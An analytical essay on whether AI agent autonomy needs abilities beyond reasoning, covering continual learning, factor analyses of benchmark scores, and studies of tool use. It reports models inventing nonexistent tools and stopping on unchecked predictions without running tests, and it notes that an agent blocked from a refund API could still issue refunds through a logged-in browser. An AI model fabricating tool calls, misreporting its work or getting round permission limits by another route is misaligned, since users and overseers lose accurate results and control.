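Suppose the agent working on the online shop has learned during the week that two files apply the discount. Given a new pricing bug, the student edits the first file and is about to run the tests. It assigns a 5% probability to opening the second file before running them, while the teacher assigns 80%. The update raises the student's probability of opening the second file at that point.

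This method needs no grader, and it gives the model feedback on every token instead of one score for the whole attempt. Patel also prefers it to training the model to predict the session's transcript, because that would reward the model for reciting the week's events rather than learning from them.

The method can only pass on what the teacher has learned, though, and it would pass on a wrong lesson as readily as a right one. In Patel's picture of late 2027, an agent works alongside someone for a week, and the model absorbs the week's lessons if that person gives a thumbs up. A programmer who approves a week of good work might also approve a bad habit that hasn't caused trouble yet.

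Another difficulty is that once the student makes a mistake, everything it writes afterwards builds on that mistake, and the teacher's advice becomes less useful. Patel thinks having the teacher rewrite the attempt from the error onwards can fix this. *Post-Training for Reasoning Is Not Post-Training for Agents* casts doubt on this, citing TCOD, a paper that tried on-policy distillation on agents and found that it worked poorly on long tasks, and another paper arguing that distillation can fail when teacher and student differ too much. If both results hold up, they are a problem for Patel's view, because the more an agent learned in a session, the more the resulting teacher would differ from its student.

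Any change to the weights also risks *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new learning overwrites old knowledge. Developers can reduce this by mixing old data with the new or by adding a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model, but Transformer reports that the second method handles only small changes. Google's Nested Learning gives a model some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly. A test model built this way, HOPE, had at most 1.3 billion parameters and beat standard designs on several benchmarks. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the approach probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less". Google's tests did not measure whether HOPE could learn new skills in real work.

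Patel also has a more speculative idea, which he calls dreaming. An agent would build a simulation of its own workplace and practise there between sessions. The game-playing system EfficientZero did something similar, playing dozens of imagined games for each step of a real one. According to Patel, EfficientZero would probably beat a human novice after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game. A workplace is much harder to simulate than an Atari game. If dreaming worked, the agent would still need environments, but it would build them itself.

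By this point Patel has abandoned one half of his December dilemma. He now says that training in environments makes an agent competent enough to be sent into the world, where it can start to learn from experience. If he is right, the training is a step towards on-the-job learning, and a laboratory that expects such learning soon could still have reason to buy environments today.

### Whether notes and long contexts are enough

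Like Patel, Lambert doubts that anyone will soon get models to learn through their weights as people do, but he thinks progress doesn't depend on it. His essay *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* replies to a June 2025 post in which Patel complained that he could spend hours correcting a model's edits to his transcripts without the model improving. Lambert answers that language models will learn continually in their own way, through longer contexts, better memory features and continued scaling. He compares the industry to aircraft builders who have stopped trying to build a bird and are trying to get from the Wright brothers' aeroplane to a 737.

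Amodei similarly told Patel that models given a million tokens of context are very good at learning and adapting within it, and that only the cost of running the model prevents longer contexts. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* reports that context lengths have been growing 30-fold a year. At that rate, a million tokens would become a billion in about two years. The longest contexts have grown much less steadily. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about 2 million tokens. In early 2026, when Transformer called it an old flagship, several companies were still advertising contexts of 1 to 2 million.

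Patel's main argument against relying on notes is an analogy with learning the saxophone. A beginner tries the instrument, fails, and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never played either, reads the notes and tries. However good the notes become, none of the students learns to play. Mowshowitz replies that an agent's notes can run to millions of tokens, that a user can send in the same "student" in the same state as often as necessary, and that an agent can write programs for itself. Voyager, an agent that explores the game Minecraft, writes such programs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes how it saves working procedures as code and reuses them. A saved procedure is closer to a skill than a note is, and Voyager's model doesn't change.

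So a lot depends on how much of a job resembles playing the saxophone. A rule that discounts round down fits in a sentence, but knowing which of a colleague's warnings to take seriously might take months to learn and be impossible to write down. Lambert's argument looks strong for jobs made up mostly of facts like the rounding rule, and Patel's looks strong for jobs that depend on such judgment. Neither Lambert nor Patel measures how common each kind of job is.

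There is a little evidence on how well the available methods work. Snorkel AI reports that on Continual Learning Bench, which tests whether agents improve with experience, leaving earlier work in the context still beats more elaborate memory systems. One such system cost eight times as much and produced a third of the gain. Snorkel AI also warns that an agent's total score can't show whether it is learning, because a stronger model scores higher even if it learns nothing. The useful measure is how much better an agent does on its twentieth task in a workplace than on its first.

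The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose reply Mowshowitz reproduces, thinks the gap between models and people is a matter of degree. In his view, people also learn by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, much as in reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each adjustment, but both are improving. Greenblatt added that this gap in learning was not what limited models on most useful tasks. Agents in mid-2025 fell short of what a human software engineer could do in three hours, which he attributed to their being bad agents or generally confused.

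Since then, the time horizons METR measures have risen to at least 16 hours, even though developers still freeze their models' weights at release. Models therefore did not need to learn on the job by updating their weights to reach that much autonomy, at least on METR's tasks. But those tasks were unlikely to reveal the problem Patel describes, because they are self-contained enough that a newcomer can do them about as well as someone who has been at the company for a year.

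If Patel is right, on-the-job learning is also one of the few parts of autonomy that a developer could withhold without making a newly released model less capable. The developer would only have to keep the weights fixed after release. Lambert would prefer this. In Interconnects, he compares models that learn from their users to social media feeds, and worries about what a company could do with a much more persuasive version. Agents with fixed weights would still learn from their contexts and saved notes, however. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues describe both as already widely used, while changes to the weights after deployment are still a research topic.

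### Permissions, observations and side effects

Zhu and Cai, whose review covers research up to the end of August 2026, also find accounts based on reasoning incomplete. They note that better reasoning can help an agent choose a goal or fill in a tool's arguments correctly, but it does not determine what the tool has permission to do, whether the information it returns is accurate, or whether an action had the right effect on the outside world. They therefore treat an agent as a combination of the model, the harness, the environment, and the person or institution that gives it authority.

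Whoever deploys an agent sets its permissions, and can give broad ones to a weak model or none to a strong one. If the shop's owner lets the agent change the live website, the agent can do more, but it doesn't get better at fixing bugs. This part of the argument is correct, but it doesn't show that autonomy, in the sense of working reliably without correction, needs an ability beyond reasoning.

The other two involve both deployment and ability. Suppose the shop's refund tool reports success as soon as it sends a request, and the bank then rejects the payment. Reasoning can't make the tool's message true, but a programmer could fix the problem by having the tool wait for the bank. A careful agent might also suspect that the message was premature and check the account. Zhu and Cai include recognising an incomplete or misleading observation among the things a model must do. The earlier disagreement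 about whether good reasoners need practice applies here too.

Zhu and Cai also separate three kinds of improvement that people often call autonomy. An agent may choose better actions, it may gain access to more tools, or its developers may get better at checking and containing what it does. They find much better evidence for progress on the first two than on the third. A coding agent whose every change is recorded in a version history can be easier to trust than a stronger model that clicks through someone's accounts.

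People who want to limit an AI's autonomy can restrict its permissions even if nobody can separate training for autonomy from training for general reasoning. An agent could remember for a year how a shop handles refunds and still need a person's approval for each one. But the limit has to cover every way of taking the same action. If the owner blocks refunds through the payment system's API but lets the agent use a browser that is logged in to that system, the agent can still issue them.

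## Whether one general ability explains scores on agentic tests

If autonomy follows from general reasoning, models that score well on reasoning tests should also score well on agentic tests, and they mostly do. In large tables of test results, a single number per model accounts for much of the variation in scores, somewhat as general intelligence does in people. The cause is less clear, because developers could produce the same pattern by improving many unrelated abilities at once.

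### How principal component analysis works

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most between models. Suppose four models take a mathematics test and an agentic test, and the average on each is 50:

| Model | Mathematics | Agentic test | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 25 | −42 | +7 |
| B | 45 | 35 | −14 | −7 |
| C | 65 | 55 | +14 | −7 |
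| D | 75 | 85 | +42 | +7 |

The method subtracts the average from each score, then finds the weights that make the weighted sum of the scores vary as much as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights could increase the variation without limit. The resulting sum is the first component. The best weights here are 0.707 for both tests, so model D's first component is 0.707 × 25 + 0.707 × 35, or about 42. The first component has a variance of 1,000, and the two tests have a total variance of 1,050 (525 each), so one number per model captures 95% of the variation.

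The second component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying uncorrelated with the first. Its weights are −0.707 for mathematics and 0.707 for the agentic test, so a high score means that a model is a better agent than its general level would suggest. Models A and D both get +7 because each does 10 points better on the agentic test than on mathematics, even though A is the worst agent of the four and D is the best.

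### General capability and "Claudiness"

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham applied this method to real scores. He used tests created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. He filled in each missing score with an estimate from the five most similar models.

The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly close together. Among the tests he lists, the weights range from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics problems). The agentic test SWE-bench Verified has a weight of 0.23. So models that are better at answering science questions also tend to be better at repairing software.

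The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on the same regularity. As Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, the index gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, then predicts the model's score as

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If one number represents each model's capability and another represents each benchmark's difficulty, a model should score 50% when the two are equal. Burnham reports that scores predicted from this single capability number per model match actual scores on 39 benchmarks very well.

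The second component is much smaller. These are its largest weights:

| Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Tasks on a computer desktop | 0.37 |
| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |
| OSWorld | Tasks on a computer desktop | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | 0.33 |
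| VPCT | Predict from a picture where a ball will land | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |

Burnham first described this component as good at agentic tasks, bad at vision and perhaps bad at mathematics. A colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models with the highest values are all Claude models, from two versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Opus 4. The five with the lowest are all from OpenAI: GPT-5, o4-mini, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of GPT-4o.

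This component seems to reflect which company built the model more than anything else. It is a poor measure of autonomy, because GPT-5 is among the five lowest models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is among the five highest, even though GPT-5's time horizon was more than three times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in METR's January estimates. It also fails to separate strong reasoners from weak ones, since it groups GPT-5 and o4-mini, which are reasoning models, with GPT-4o, which is not.

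The component may also be partly noise. Burnham used parallel analysis to compare it with the components that the same method finds in random tables of the same shape, and found it only borderline significant. Later data support the pattern, however. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) computed separate capability indices for the two subjects and found that most generations of Claude did better at software engineering, and worse at mathematics, than their general level would suggest. But Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within 1 point of their general level in mathematics while keeping their advantage in software. This suggests that much of the earlier weakness in mathematics came from Anthropic's choices rather than a fixed trade-off between the two subjects.

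These separate indices can't show whether AI has improved faster at software engineering than at mathematics, because Epoch AI scales both to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

### Correlations between pairs of tests

Epoch AI has also compared about 15 benchmarks in pairs, using rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for tests in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for tests in different categories.

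The small difference between 0.79 and 0.68 is weaker evidence for a general ability than it looks. Epoch had no category for agentic tests, so 0.68 is not a correlation between reasoning and acting. Epoch also accepted pairs of tests with only five models in common. With five models, two tests that agree perfectly have a correlation of 1, and swapping the first and third models on one test lowers it to 0.6.

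The range of model release dates also affects how closely a benchmark agrees with others. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 above GPT-2 XL. Fiction.liveBench, another of the benchmarks, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other tests.

### The "deep" and "contingent" worlds

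Burnham offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In what he calls the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and work on one does not improve the others, but developers improve them all because customers want them all.

Some AI systems have been good at only one task, and others at many. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict text from the web, yet they beat specialized systems at many language tasks.

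Claim (3) would be false in the deep world, where nobody could fund autonomy separately from general ability, but true in the contingent world, where a developer could stop paying for agentic skills. The deep world would not establish claim (1), because developers would still want simulated offices if practice in them raised the one underlying ability faster than mathematics problems did.

Burnham thinks the second component is weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. He gives more weight to what developers spend on specialized training data.

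Both worlds are also more extreme than most people's views. In Amodei's view, for example, developers pay for many kinds of practice, and models also improve at things they did not practice.

Burnham suggests finding an unusual test that no developer has trained for and checking whether scores on it still correlate with general capability. They should if one general ability explains test scores. However, outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't easily tell which tests are unusual. Burnham also suspects that tests on which top models do badly attract more attention, which would bias the choice of test.

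### How unrelated abilities can rise together

Suppose mathematical and agentic ability have nothing to do with each other, and training one never improves the other. Four companies each release a model every year for four years. They all spend money on both abilities, so the average score on each test rises from 20 to 40, 60 and then 80. Each company also has its own strengths, worth 10 points above or below the average:

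| Company | Year 1: mathematics | Year 1: agentic | Year 4: mathematics | Year 4: agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong at both | 30 | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| Strong at mathematics | 30 | 10 | 90 | 70 |
| Strong at agents | 10 | 30 | 70 | 90 |
| Weak at both | 10 | 10 | 70 | 70 |

Within any one year, the correlation between the two tests is zero. Across all 16 models, the yearly rise contributes a variance of 500 to each test and the companies' strengths contribute 100. The tests share only the yearly rise, so their correlation is 500/600, or 0.83. The first principal component accounts for 92% of the variance, even though the example contains no general ability.

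One can check for this by subtracting from each score the score expected from the model's release date. This removes the correlation in the invented table but leaves most of it in real scores. Krakauer (2026) did this in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* for 19 models and five tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between the tests stayed positive, though none of the tests was agentic.

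*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) addresses the question more directly. It covers 96 configurations of recent models, some of them the same model at different reasoning settings, and twelve tests, four of which involve paid work or the use of tools over many steps. Adjusting for release date lowered the first factor's share of the variation common to the tests from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the true effect could be anything from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33.

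This is evidence against the simplest version of the contingent world, in which scores correlate only because every ability improves with time, but it doesn't rule out other versions. A company with more money than its competitors can pay to improve its models at both mathematics and agentic tasks in the same year, and they would then lead on both tests. Model size could have a similar effect. Zhu cites *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), in which adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu could not repeat that adjustment because most leading companies don't publish their models' sizes.

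Adjusting for date can also remove too much. If a real general ability improved every year, the adjustment would subtract that improvement along with everything else that changed.

### Whether agentic tests form a group of their own

Zhu used two methods to check whether the four economic and agentic tests measure something separate. The first was to look for an additional factor shared by those tests. Under a rule fixed before the analysis, the whole table had only one factor. The four tests formed a group only when Zhu forced the method to extract three factors.

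The second method was to hide one test and predict its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of those eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. So a single average leaves out some information, but the extra factors improved predictions of the other eight tests by at least as much, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to autonomy. The result also reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well.

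Hiding one agentic test still leaves three others to predict its score from. Hiding all four at once would better show whether reasoning explains agentic scores, but Zhu did not do this.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* likewise finds a single factor, which explains 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten tests. This adds less support than an independent dataset would, because both analyses used scores from the same leaderboard, run by the company Artificial Analysis.

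### A model with four axes

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab reached a different result in September 2026 with a statistical model that does have an agentic axis. It gives every test-taker four abilities instead of one, and every benchmark four positive weights, a difficulty and a score that one could get by guessing. The expected score is

guessing score + (1 − guessing score) × S(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ − difficulty)

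where the *a*s are the abilities, the *w*s are the benchmark's weights, and S is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch's index. On a test with four options, guessing gives 0.25. A test-taker whose weighted abilities exactly equal the difficulty should therefore score 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.63.

The lab did not decide in advance what the four abilities were. It fitted the model and then named each axis after the benchmarks that depended on it most:

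| Axis | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA science questions, FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro and other long tasks |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests that most models now find easy |

The lab compared the four-axis version with a single-axis version by estimating how well each would predict a score left out of the data. The measure is the sum of the log probability densities that a version assigns to the left-out scores. The four-axis version scored about 1,000 higher, with a standard error of 33, so the improvement is very unlikely to be chance.

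However, the improvement may have little to do with agents. The test-takers included groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Most people find the abstract puzzles easy and the science questions nearly impossible, while the reverse is true of many AI models. A single axis can't produce both orders, so some of the gain of 1,000 must come from separating people from machines. The lab doesn't report how much of the gain would remain if the data covered only AI models. Moving from three axes to four improved the predictions by about 191, but that doesn't isolate the effect of the agentic axis either, because different runs with three axes produced different sets of axes.

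The table is also sparse, with scores in only 6% of its cells, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. The lab therefore required the estimates to place experts at least as high as less skilled people on every axis, and favoured estimates in which each new release in a family of models was better than the one before. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same axes.

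Four of those runs still placed the human groups differently from the rest, with the largest change on the agentic axis. In the majority of runs, the best AI models had passed every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning but were only just reaching the level of a skilled generalist as agents, which would fit the view that autonomy lags behind reasoning and needs something beyond it. In the other four, the human groups were much lower on the agentic axis, and the models were close to passing all of them. The human baselines on that axis rest on only a handful of measurements.

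The formula also adds the abilities together, so strong reasoning can make up for weak agentic skills. People who think autonomy needs abilities of its own would often deny this. An agent that can't undo a bad edit may fail however well it reasons. The lab tried a version in which a test-taker needs every ability at once, but the fitting procedure did not converge. We therefore can't use the four-axis model to test whether strong reasoning makes up for weak agentic skills, because the formula already assumes this.

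### From prediction to cause

Non-agentic tests can predict agentic scores well. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) chose 100 questions from 19 non-agentic benchmarks for each of four agentic tests. They fitted a formula to 13 models' scores and used it to predict the fourteenth's, repeating this for every model. The predictions were off by 3.8 points on average and ranked pairs of models correctly 84% of the time.

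This doesn't show that agents need only the abilities that ordinary tests measure, because questions can predict an agent's score without testing the abilities it needs. For SWE-bench Verified, 65 of the 100 questions involved understanding images, although the test is about repairing code from a written description. Song and colleagues explain that the visual questions separated good models from bad ones, whereas most of the 14 models could already handle the ordinary coding questions. The visual questions probably predict success because companies that build better coding agents also build models with better vision, so the result isn't evidence that training a coding agent on visual puzzles would improve it.

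*APTBench* (2025) found the opposite with a different comparison. Models' scores on general tests before their final training were poor predictors of the finished models' scores as agents. One would expect this if autonomy comes from the final training, but many of the models also had nearly the same general scores, which left little variation to predict from.

Psychologists have argued about the same problem in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. Krakauer distinguishes general intelligence as a statistical summary of this pattern from general intelligence as its cause. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that this pattern doesn't require such a cause, because different tests can draw on overlapping sets of small skills. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills, and each test depends equally on 60 of them, chosen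 at random. Two tests would share 36 skills on average, and their scores would have a correlation of about 36/60, or 0.6.

Thomson's picture differs from both of Burnham's worlds for a developer who wants to withhold autonomy. If mathematics and agentic work were two such tests, the developer could refuse to train the 24 skills that only agentic work needs, but training the 36 it shares with mathematics would still produce a better agent.

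A table of scores can't distinguish Thomson's picture from a single general ability, because both predict that scores on different tests will be correlated. To tell them apart, someone would have to improve one skill and see which scores rise. The existing tables contain few natural experiments like this, since nearly all leading developers have worked on reasoning and agentic skills together. The tables are a fairly good guide to how a typical new model will do as an agent, but not to how it would have done without agentic training.

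## Models that reason well and act badly, and the reverse

*GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) separates reasoning from acting by keeping the reasoning problem the same and changing only whether the model has to find the facts itself. It uses problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems that leading models solve easily.

### School mathematics with the facts hidden

The researchers split each problem into a question and its premises, then had a language model write up each premise as a document, such as a receipt or a price label. The agent receives only the question, for example "How much more did Kelly pay than Becky in May 1990?" It has to search a database of 32,315 documents to find what each of them bought, at what price and with what discount. The search tool returns the five closest matches, and the agent can request further pages of results or try other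 words, for up to 50 rounds.

Because rewriting the problems could have made some unsolvable, Zhu and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each question with the right documents and kept only the 7,323 problems it answered correctly. So if a stronger model fails on one of these, it has most likely failed to find the documents.

| Model | Correct answers | Searches per problem | Problems with every document found | Searches that returned to an earlier topic |
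|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68% | 13.3 | 53% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 10.0 | 52% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 7.4 | 42% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 2.9 | 25% | 7% |
| Kimi K2 | 37% | 5.4 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19% | 0.9 | 8% | 0% |

The scores come from samples of 100 problems, so differences of a few points mean little. Every model answered some problems correctly without finding all the documents for them. The models may have guessed some of those answers from partial information or remembered the original problems.

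Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, reasons well but acts badly. The arithmetic was trivial for it, but it usually stopped after about three searches. Its score rose to 62% when the researchers shrank the database to a sixteenth of its original size. Claude Sonnet 4 did much better than Gemini on the full database while writing about 730 tokens per problem, a tenth of what GPT-5 wrote. The amount of reasoning a model writes is therefore a poor predictor of how well it searches.

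Making a model search for longer doesn't reliably help either. When the researchers told Kimi K2 to carry on each time it tried to stop, its searches rose from 5 to 25 per problem, but its score rose only from 37% to 40%. The same instruction raised one Llama 4 model's score from 13% to 26% and lowered another's from 20% to 13%.

### Returning to an earlier search

Zhu and colleagues think a willingness to return to areas already searched distinguishes the better agents. They sorted the documents into 250 groups by meaning and matched each search to the nearest group. A search counts as a return if the agent has searched that group before and looked elsewhere in between. On the question about Kelly and Becky, o3 searched the financial records using the word "ledger" and missed what it needed. After trying another group, it returned to the financial records with plainer words and found the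 record of Becky's discount.

Models that returned more often scored higher, and the correlation was strong. Returning resembles the "wait" in a chain of thought, when a model stops to reconsider an earlier step. Many models that do this in mathematics rarely do it when searching, which suggests that the habit doesn't automatically transfer to search.

However, the correlation could arise even if returning doesn't help. An agent that searches once has nothing to return to, so the share of returns partly measures persistence. The researchers also added two tools, Explore and Revisit, which work exactly like the ordinary search tool but come with instructions to look in new places and to go back to old ones. With these tools, DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 19% to 42%. But none of its searches counted as a return before or after the change, so something else must have caused the improvement.

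Kimi K2's 18-point lead over DeepSeek-V3 looks like the effect of agentic training, since neither model writes a long chain of thought and K2's developer, Moonshot AI, trained it to work as an agent. But the models come from different companies and differ in size and training data, any of which could matter. The lead also depended on the set-up. With the Explore and Revisit tools, K2 scored 46% and its lead shrank to 4 points. DeepSeek-V3's score fell to 8% when the prompt included worked examples, so its own scores varied across set-ups by more than the original 18-point gap.

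Much of K2's advantage therefore seems to be that it searches readily without being told to. That matters for an unsupervised agent, but a developer can add an instruction to search to the harness once, which is much easier than teaching a model an ability it lacks.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and DeepSeek-R1

In late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same as o1 on SWE-bench Verified, although it wrote no long chain of thought and was far worse at competition mathematics. Its skill at repairing software did not come from the kind of training that produced o1.

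o1's performance as an agent depended heavily on the harness. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) found that o1 fixed 29.1% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified when it wrote its actions as ordinary text, and 47.7% when it used native function calling, a structured format for tool requests that the model supports directly. Someone who saw only the lower score would conclude that o1 reasoned well but acted badly, whereas the higher score suggests a capable agent. On a separate test of tool requests over several turns, the structured format raised o1's score only from 36% to 41%, so Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format explains the whole improvement on SWE-bench Verified.

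DeepSeek-R1 allows a cleaner comparison, because DeepSeek built it from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3. Reinforcement learning made R1 much better at mathematics, but DeepSeek reported that it was weak at function calling and hardly better than V3 at software engineering. Cuadron and colleagues note that R1 did not have extensive reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks. One would expect this pattern if acting needs its own training.

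R1's poor results as an agent are good evidence against the claim that reasoning is enough, at least for a model of its strength. But some of its trouble may have been with formats rather than with acting. On GSM-Agent, R1 answered fewer than 1% of the problems and made almost no searches. Zhu and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because it uses a different format for tool requests.

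### Reasoning models that stop using their tools

Training a model to reason can also make it less likely to use tools. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a tool for running Python code and trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that need a lot of reasoning. The model scored well from the start but rarely ran code. As training continued, its tool calls fell to zero, even though the reward included a bonus of 0.1 for each call, up to a limit.

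GRPO scores attempts at the same problem against each other. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts use no tool and are mostly right, while the only one that runs code gets the answer wrong. Training then makes running code less likely. Once no attempt runs code, they all miss the bonus, so it has no effect on what the model learns.

*Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports a milder version in a model that works with images. The model used a tool in about 27% of its attempts at the start of training, and the share stayed between 20% and 35%. On about 40% of the questions where it tried a tool, every attempt with a tool failed. The corresponding figure for attempts without tools was about 25%. This comparison makes tools look worse than they are, because roughly two of the eight attempts at each question use a tool, and two attempts are more likely to all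 fail than six, even if each has the same chance of success.

Avoiding the tool wasn't obviously a mistake for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, since it could already solve many of the problems without running code. Yu and colleagues add that such models do use search tools when a question depends on facts they don't know. Their results for the ordinary version of the model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, show more clearly that a model can reason well and act badly:

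| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 63.3% | 47.4% | 52.0% | 35.1% |
| With tools, before agentic training | 17.9% | 16.3% | 44.3% | 23.0% |
| With tools, after agentic training | 72.6% | 70.0% | 58.5% | 26.8% |

Before the agentic training, the same model scored 45 points lower on the same mathematics exam with tools than without them. The researchers then trained it on about 3,000 recorded examples of tool use, and then with reinforcement learning on 30,000 problems. This more than made up the loss in mathematics and science, though some of the gain may have come from better reasoning rather than better tool use. In programming, the trained agent still did worse than the original model had without tools.

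The model's score depended heavily on the kind of example used for fine-tuning. Before any reinforcement learning, it averaged 33% on AIME 2024 when fine-tuned on recordings of complete attempts, in which a model decides to call a tool, checks the result and sometimes changes its plan. It averaged only 4% when fine-tuned on written solutions with steps replaced by tool calls. Those solutions show what a tool call looks like but contain little information about when to make one.

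The recorded examples also got Qwen3-4B-Thinking to use tools again. But after reinforcement learning it only matched the ordinary model, so its earlier training in long reasoning gave it no lasting advantage as an agent. Yu and colleagues suggest that it had to unlearn working everything out internally while it learned to use tools. They tested this on models with only 4 billion parameters, and larger models may not have the same problem. Careful thought did help in other parts of the study, where the strongest agents reasoned for longer before each tool call, made fewer calls, and succeeded with more than 70% of them.

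Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beacon*, tried to train models to judge better when a tool is necessary. They first tested four models that can manipulate images with tools. Their measure averages how often a model avoids tools on problems it can solve without them and how often it uses them on problems it can't. A model that always or never used tools would score 50%, and most of the four scored close to that or lower.

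The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Beacon, with a reward that depends on the other attempts at the same problem. A correct attempt that uses code earns 0.25 if any attempt succeeds without code, and 1 if none does. Beacon scored about 2 points higher with tools available than without them. This gain is small, but most of the earlier models had gained very little from their tools. Wang and colleagues also gave the model hints on the hardest problems during training, so the new reward accounts for only part of the gain.

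### Overthinking

An agent can also use its tools but pay too little attention to what they return. Cuadron and colleagues use *overthinking* to mean relying on reasoning about the environment instead of observing it. They collected 3,908 attempts by 19 models at SWE-bench Verified, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each from 0 to 10 without information on whether the fix had worked. It gave high scores for planning at length but acting little, for issuing several dependent actions without waiting for results, and for stopping because of a prediction it hadn't checked. The online shop's agent would be overthinking if it edited the pricing file, reasoned that the test must now pass, and stopped without running it.

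Reasoning models had an average overthinking score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for other models. This is much less than the nearly threefold difference that the paper's introduction claims. Models with higher scores fixed fewer bugs, but that is partly because the score counts mistakes that are themselves likely to make an agent fail, such as stopping without running the tests.

The evidence also doesn't show that thinking more causes the problem. With high reasoning effort, o1 had a slightly lower overthinking score than with low effort (2.4 against 2.8) and fixed more of the bugs (29.1% against 21.0%). The reasoning model QwQ-32B scored almost the same on overthinking as the ordinary model Qwen2.5-32B, and DeepSeek-R1 scored close to DeepSeek-V3. Giving o1 a better connection to its tools, through native function calling, lowered its score from 2.43 to 1.05, a much larger drop than higher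 reasoning effort produced.

Cuadron and colleagues also cut the cost of using o1 by running it twice at low effort and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking score. This fixed 27.3% of the bugs for $800, compared with 29.1% for $1,400 at high effort.

### Invented tools

Some models call tools that don't exist. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, wrote requests for 296 tools, each of which needs one particular tool, such as a clock for the current time in a certain village. They then gave the model either no tool or an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The model should say that it can't help. The percentages below are how often it instead made up a tool or misused the one it had:

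| Model | Version | No tool available | Only an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained on R1's reasoning | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

The errors also increased when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B only on school mathematics, with no tools involved. In another experiment, they trained the model on tool-using tasks in two ways that differed only in whether it had to reason before each call. The error rate when no tool was available rose from 34.8% to 41.4% without the reasoning step and to 90.2% with it.

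Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase to reasoning itself. But the version that reasoned also learned much more from the training, ending with an average reward of 0.45 compared with 0.28 for the other version. Some of the difference could therefore come from how much the training changed each model. The training also made the version that reasoned better at using tools, raising its score on an independent test of tool requests over several turns from 13.6% to 23.5%, but worse at recognising when none of its tools would work.

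A model that invents a tool and one that refuses to use a real tool may both be relying on text they generated themselves when they need information from outside. Reasoning training encourages this, because a mathematics problem normally contains everything needed to solve it. A model trained on thousands of such problems never has to detect that something is missing.

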